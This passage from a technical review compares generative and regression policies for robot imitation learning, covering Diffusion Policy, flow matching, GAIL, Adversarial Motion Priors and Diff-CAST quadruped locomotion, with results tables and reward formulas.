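The gain is largest for the precise insertion, not for the task that allows either order, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from handling several modes. Florence and colleagues argue that regression also has difficulty with abrupt changes of action. In a simulated task with only one correct action in each state but a sudden switch between two goals, the implicit policy succeeded 95% of the time in up to 16 dimensions, while regression reached that rate only in up to 8.

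A model that can represent several modes can still fail for other reasons. On a simulated pushing task with camera images, a mixture density network succeeded in 10% of runs, compared with 87% for a policy trained with squared error and 100% for the implicit policy.

### Diffusion Policy

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) generates a sequence of future actions by diffusion, executes the first few, and then plans again. Executing eight actions at a time worked best on most tasks.

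Planning a sequence avoids the jitter that arises when a policy draws every action separately. If the policy chose left or right independently at each of 100 steps, the robot would typically end up only about 10 steps to one side, so its path would again be close to the average.

Chi and colleagues illustrate this with Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. From one position, the robot can go around the block on either side. Diffusion Policy used both sides about equally often and kept to one side within each run. Implicit behaviour cloning and LSTM-GMM, a recurrent network that outputs a mixture of Gaussians, each favoured one side. BET, a transformer that first chooses a cluster of actions, switched between the sides within a run.

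The table shows how often each method completed three of the tasks, with the best version of Diffusion Policy in each row.

| Task | LSTM-GMM | Implicit policy | BET | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push two blocks into targets, simulated | 1% | 0% | 71% | 94% |
| Complete four kitchen tasks, simulated | 34% | 24% | 44% | 99% |
| Push-T on a real robot | 20% | 0% | not reported | 95% |

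Chi and colleagues report that their diffusion policy improved on the best earlier results by an average of 46.9% across 15 tasks. They attribute the implicit policy's failures to unstable training, which occurs when the random counterexamples give a poor estimate of the normalizing constant. Diffusion learns only the slope of the log-density, which does not depend on that constant.

None of the three methods compared with Diffusion Policy was a regression policy with the same network and action sequences. The results therefore don't show how much Diffusion Policy gained from representing several modes and how much from a better network.

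Other researchers have looked for simpler ways to represent several modes. *IMLE Policy* (Rana, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies Li and Malik's implicit maximum likelihood estimation to robot control. Its policy needs only one network pass, and in a toy problem it learned several modes from 20 samples. *EBGAN-MDN* (2025) trains a mixture density network against an energy function that acts as the discriminator.

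### Do generative policies succeed because they handle several modes?

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared regression and flow-matching policies with identical networks on 28 benchmarks. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly those that demand precision, such as Tool Hang, in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, which researchers often cite as a task with several modes.

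They then tested whether the flow policies had learned several modes at all:

- **Sampled actions.** They drew many actions in states with two equally good options, such as a position on the T's axis of symmetry. The actions formed a single cluster.
- **Averaged actions.** They had the robot execute the mean of 64 sampled actions. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% in the kitchen and from 80% to 76% on Tool Hang.
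- **One action per state.** They replaced the human demonstrations with runs of a policy that had no randomness. Flow matching still beat regression, by 72% to 64%.

The last test supports their conclusion less firmly than the other two. The success rates were 78% and 58% with the original demonstrations, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8 with the new ones. Variation in the human demonstrations may therefore explain more than half of the original gap. The new demonstrations could also have been easier to imitate in other ways, since a trained network produced them.

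Pan and colleagues attribute the missing modes to sparse data. A Push-T state has five numbers: the block's position and angle, and the pusher's position. A grid with ten values for each has 100,000 cells, and 200 demonstrations of up to 300 steps fill at most 60,000 of them. The data rarely include different actions for the same state, so a network can fit "left" in one state and "right" in a nearby one.

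A regression policy can then still vary its behavior. In 1,000 simulated kitchen runs per method, it completed the tasks in about as many different orders as flow matching did. This agrees with the obstacle calculation, in which small differences in starting position led an averaging policy to pass on both sides of the obstacle. Pan and colleagues also confirm that regression produces an action in between when the data really contain two actions for one state.

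To find out what does help on precise tasks, they built a policy with only two steps:

1. The network predicts an action from the observation, by ordinary regression.
2. The same network receives 0.9 times that prediction and predicts the action again. In training, it learns this step from recorded actions scaled by 0.9, with a little noise added.

Both steps use squared error. On the hardest group of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, this policy succeeded in 82.2% of runs, against 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for regression. The advantage disappeared without the training noise or the second step.

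This policy cannot reproduce both routes around the obstacle. If demonstrators choose each side equally often, the first step gives 0 and the second, ideally, gives 0 again. If 70% go right, the first step gives 0.4 and the second gives almost +1. When most demonstrators choose the same side, the second step moves the averaged action close to their choice, which may be all that a robot needs.

Pan and colleagues found no difference in prediction error on held-out demonstrations that would explain the gains. Instead, the successful policies stayed closer to plausible actions after the robot had drifted into unfamiliar states, though it is unknown why. Their finding is consistent with Explorative Modeling matching Diffusion Policy's success in a single pass, since both results suggest that these tasks require few modes.

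### Matching the demonstrators' behaviour adversarially

Behaviour cloning trains only on states that demonstrators visited, so small errors can take a robot to states for which it has no data. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), known as GAIL, compares what happens when the policy runs. A discriminator learns to tell the policy's pairs of states and actions from the demonstrators' pairs, and the policy receives the reward

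−log(1 − D(state, action))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. A robot that heads for the obstacle reaches states that no demonstrator visited, and the discriminator gives these a low score. However, Florence and colleagues note that such methods can need millions of interactions with the environment.

GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of pairs. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) describes how the f-GAN approach extends this to any f-divergence. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) treats behaviour cloning as minimising the forward KL. It argues that both behaviour cloning and GAIL often interpolate between modes, and recommends the reverse KL because imitating any one mode is enough for many tasks. *Non-Adversarial Imitation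 Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also focuses on the reverse KL, because averaged behaviour can be dangerous. *f-GAIL* (2020) instead learns a suitable divergence from the demonstrations.

The claim about GAIL depends on how far apart the modes are. When they are well separated, as in the waving example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is lower for a single mode than for a blend. GAIL should therefore interpolate mainly when the routes lie close together, or when its discriminator is too weak to separate them.

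A missing mode is also less of a problem for a robot than for an animator. A robot that always passes an obstacle on the right still reaches its goal, unless something later blocks that side.

### Adversarial Motion Priors

Recordings of people contain poses but not the forces that produced them, so GAIL cannot use them directly. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, short for Adversarial Motion Priors, solve this by showing the discriminator transitions between two consecutive states. It learns to output +1 for recorded transitions and −1 for those of a simulated character. The character's reward for its style of movement is

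max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²)

A second reward measures progress on a task, such as walking in a given direction, and the two have equal weight. If a transition has density p in the recordings and q in the character's own motion, the ideal discriminator outputs (p − q)/(p + q), which gives these rewards:

| Transition | Ideal D | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs only in the recordings | +1 | 1 |
| Equally common in both | 0 | 0.75 |
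| Twice as common in the character's motion | −⅓ | 0.56 |
| Occurs only in the character's motion | −1 | 0 |

A character learning to wave would earn a reward for a realistic wave with either arm, but none for raising both arms halfway. It never has to match a particular recording or its timing. Its policy is a Gaussian of fixed width around one action, the same kind that averages under behaviour cloning. It does not average here because the reward depends on what the character does, not on how probable the recorded motions are under its policy.

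A simulated humanoid trained on 434 seconds of recordings from eight people walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, although nobody had labelled the gaits. When Peng and colleagues trained it on walking clips alone, it never ran and fell short of the faster target speeds. In another task, the humanoid learned to walk up to a target and punch it from clips that each showed either walking or punching. It could combine the two because the discriminator scores about a thirtieth of a second of motion at a time, regardless of what came before.

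A discriminator with such a short view can also miss faults. When it did not receive explicit velocities as input, the character held a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling.

Peng and colleagues also compared AMP with motion tracking, which rewards a character for staying close to one reference clip at every moment. Tracking does not average either, because it has a single target at a time. After each character's motion was aligned in time with the reference clip, tracking had lower pose error than AMP on 18 of 20 clips. For walking, joints were off by an average of 1.8 cm with tracking and 3.0 cm with AMP. On the front flip clip, instead of flipping, the AMP character shuffled forwards to avoid falling.

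AMP is also prone to mode collapse. Peng and colleagues report that, given a large and varied dataset, the policy tends to imitate only a small part of it. The rewards in the table show why this can persist. If the recordings contain left-arm and right-arm waves equally often, a character that always waves with its right arm gets a reward of 0.56 per transition. A left-arm wave would get nearly 1, but the character would first have to try one, and movements between the two waves get almost no reward.

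### Replacing or redirecting the discriminator

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Diffusion Priors for High-Fidelity and Versatile Quadruped Locomotion*, address this collapse with Diff-CAST, a system for a four-legged robot. Instead of AMP's discriminator, it uses a diffusion model that denoises each transition twice, once under the label "expert" and once under the label "agent". If the errors are L₊ and L₋, the reward is

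D = e^(−L₊) / (e^(−L₊) + e^(−L₋))

The diffusion model still learns to distinguish recorded transitions from the robot's own, so the training remains adversarial. The only changes are to the discriminator's form and its input, which now includes the commanded velocity.

The team trained on about ten minutes of unlabelled recordings. With AMP, the robot kept the same stepping rhythm at every speed, but with Diff-CAST it walked below 1 metre per second, trotted at about 2, and bounded above 3. The table shows how far the robot strayed from a straight 40-metre path and its Fréchet Gait Distance, which measures how much its movements differ from the recordings.

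| Version | Deviation from the path | Fréchet Gait Distance |
|---|---|---|
| AMP | 26.9 m | 4,174 |
| Diff-CAST | 1.1 m | 489 |
| Diff-CAST without symmetry and rotation measures | 25.0 m | 349 |
| Diff-CAST without hardware-safety measures | 12.6 m | 1,845 |

Removing only the safety measures nearly quadruples the gait distance, so the eightfold improvement over AMP probably does not come from the diffusion model alone.

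A discriminator can also train a character to copy a reference motion exactly. In *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) give the discriminator the difference between the character's state and the reference state at the same moment. Its only positive example is a vector of zeros, which represents perfect tracking. The discriminator learns how to weigh errors in position, rotation and speed, which engineers usually do by hand. Without a penalty on its gradient, it could reject every non-zero error equally, and the character would have no direction for improvement.

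The method matched the quality of leading tracking systems on acrobatic clips, but it lacks AMP's freedom because a perfect left-arm wave scores badly when the reference shows the right arm. Whether adversarial training lets a character depart from its reference depends on the discriminator's input.

### Symmetry that engineers want

Peng and colleagues list symmetry among the rules of thumb that animators have long added to objectives to make simulated motion look natural. Diff-CAST imposes it in two ways. It adds a mirrored copy of every recording, and it penalises the policy π for responding differently to mirrored situations:

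‖π(s, v) − M π(Ms, Mv)‖²

Here s is the robot's state, v is the commanded velocity, and M swaps left and right. The symmetry measure is meant to remove biases in the recordings, which made the robot turn when it should have walked straight. Over the 40-metre path, the robot's heading drifted by 2.07 radians without the symmetry and rotation measures and by 0.13 with them. The gait distance worsened from 349 to 489, as expected if the recorded animals did not move symmetrically.

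Under this penalty, a robot with its left foreleg forward may do anything, as long as it would do the mirror image with its right foreleg forward. The poses themselves need not be symmetric, so an ordinary trot satisfies the penalty even though the left and right legs are never in step.

A gait can be symmetric in every frame and still be correct. At high speed the robot bounds, moving its two front legs together and its two hind legs together. Averaging a trot with its mirror image would also make the left and right legs move together, but it would cancel most of their swing, so stride length distinguishes an averaged trot from a bound.
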